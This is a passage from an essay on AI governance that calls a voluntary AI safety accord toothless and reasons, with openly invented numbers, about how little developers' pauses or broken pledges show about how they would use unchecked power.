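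The companies took on almost no obligations. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by someone who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies, points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. They use "will" only for regular meetings on standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it gives no official the power to punish a company that ignores it.

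The accord also does not make a breach easy to recognise, unlike the English Parliament's list of 1689. It states what the signatories believe companies should do, so a company could hardly be shown to have broken it. Signing required little of a company beyond paying for an audit, and refusing in front of the president and five competitors might have done it more harm.

### How much a pause can reveal

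Most of these decisions happened while competitors, investors, regulators and journalists were watching, so they are weak evidence of what the same people would do if nobody could object. Suppose 20 of 100 developers would stay within limits even with unchecked power, and all 100 face a safety problem under close scrutiny. Eighteen of the 20 pause. So do 56 of the other 80, because they fear lawsuits, bad publicity or new laws. Only 18 of the 74 that pause would restrain themselves if unchecked, so seeing a developer pause raises the estimated chance that it would do so from 20 per cent to just 24 per cent.

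Now suppose that nobody could have discovered the problem or punished a developer for ignoring it. Eighteen of the 20 restrained developers still pause, but only eight of the others do. A developer who pauses then has a 69 per cent chance of being restrained. All these numbers are invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them. A decision is evidence of a person's character only to the extent that people of different character would have decided differently.

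The same reasoning applies to broken promises. Under strong competition, even a developer who would handle unchecked power well might break a pledge to pause, for fear that a less careful rival would take the lead. If 12 of the 20 restrained developers broke the pledge, and 64 of the other 80, restrained developers would make up 16 per cent of those who broke it, compared with 20 per cent of all developers. Anthropic's reversal in February 2026 is therefore a reason to distrust voluntary pledges, but only a slight reason to expect its leaders to abuse power they don't yet have.

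Competition can make it hard to infer a company's intentions, good or bad, from its behavior, and a large lead would make this somewhat easier. The most informative evidence would be a decision by a company that knew it was far ahead, had something substantial to gain, and expected nobody to find out. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes could record such decisions, including those that never reach the press. But their records would show how developers behave under supervision.
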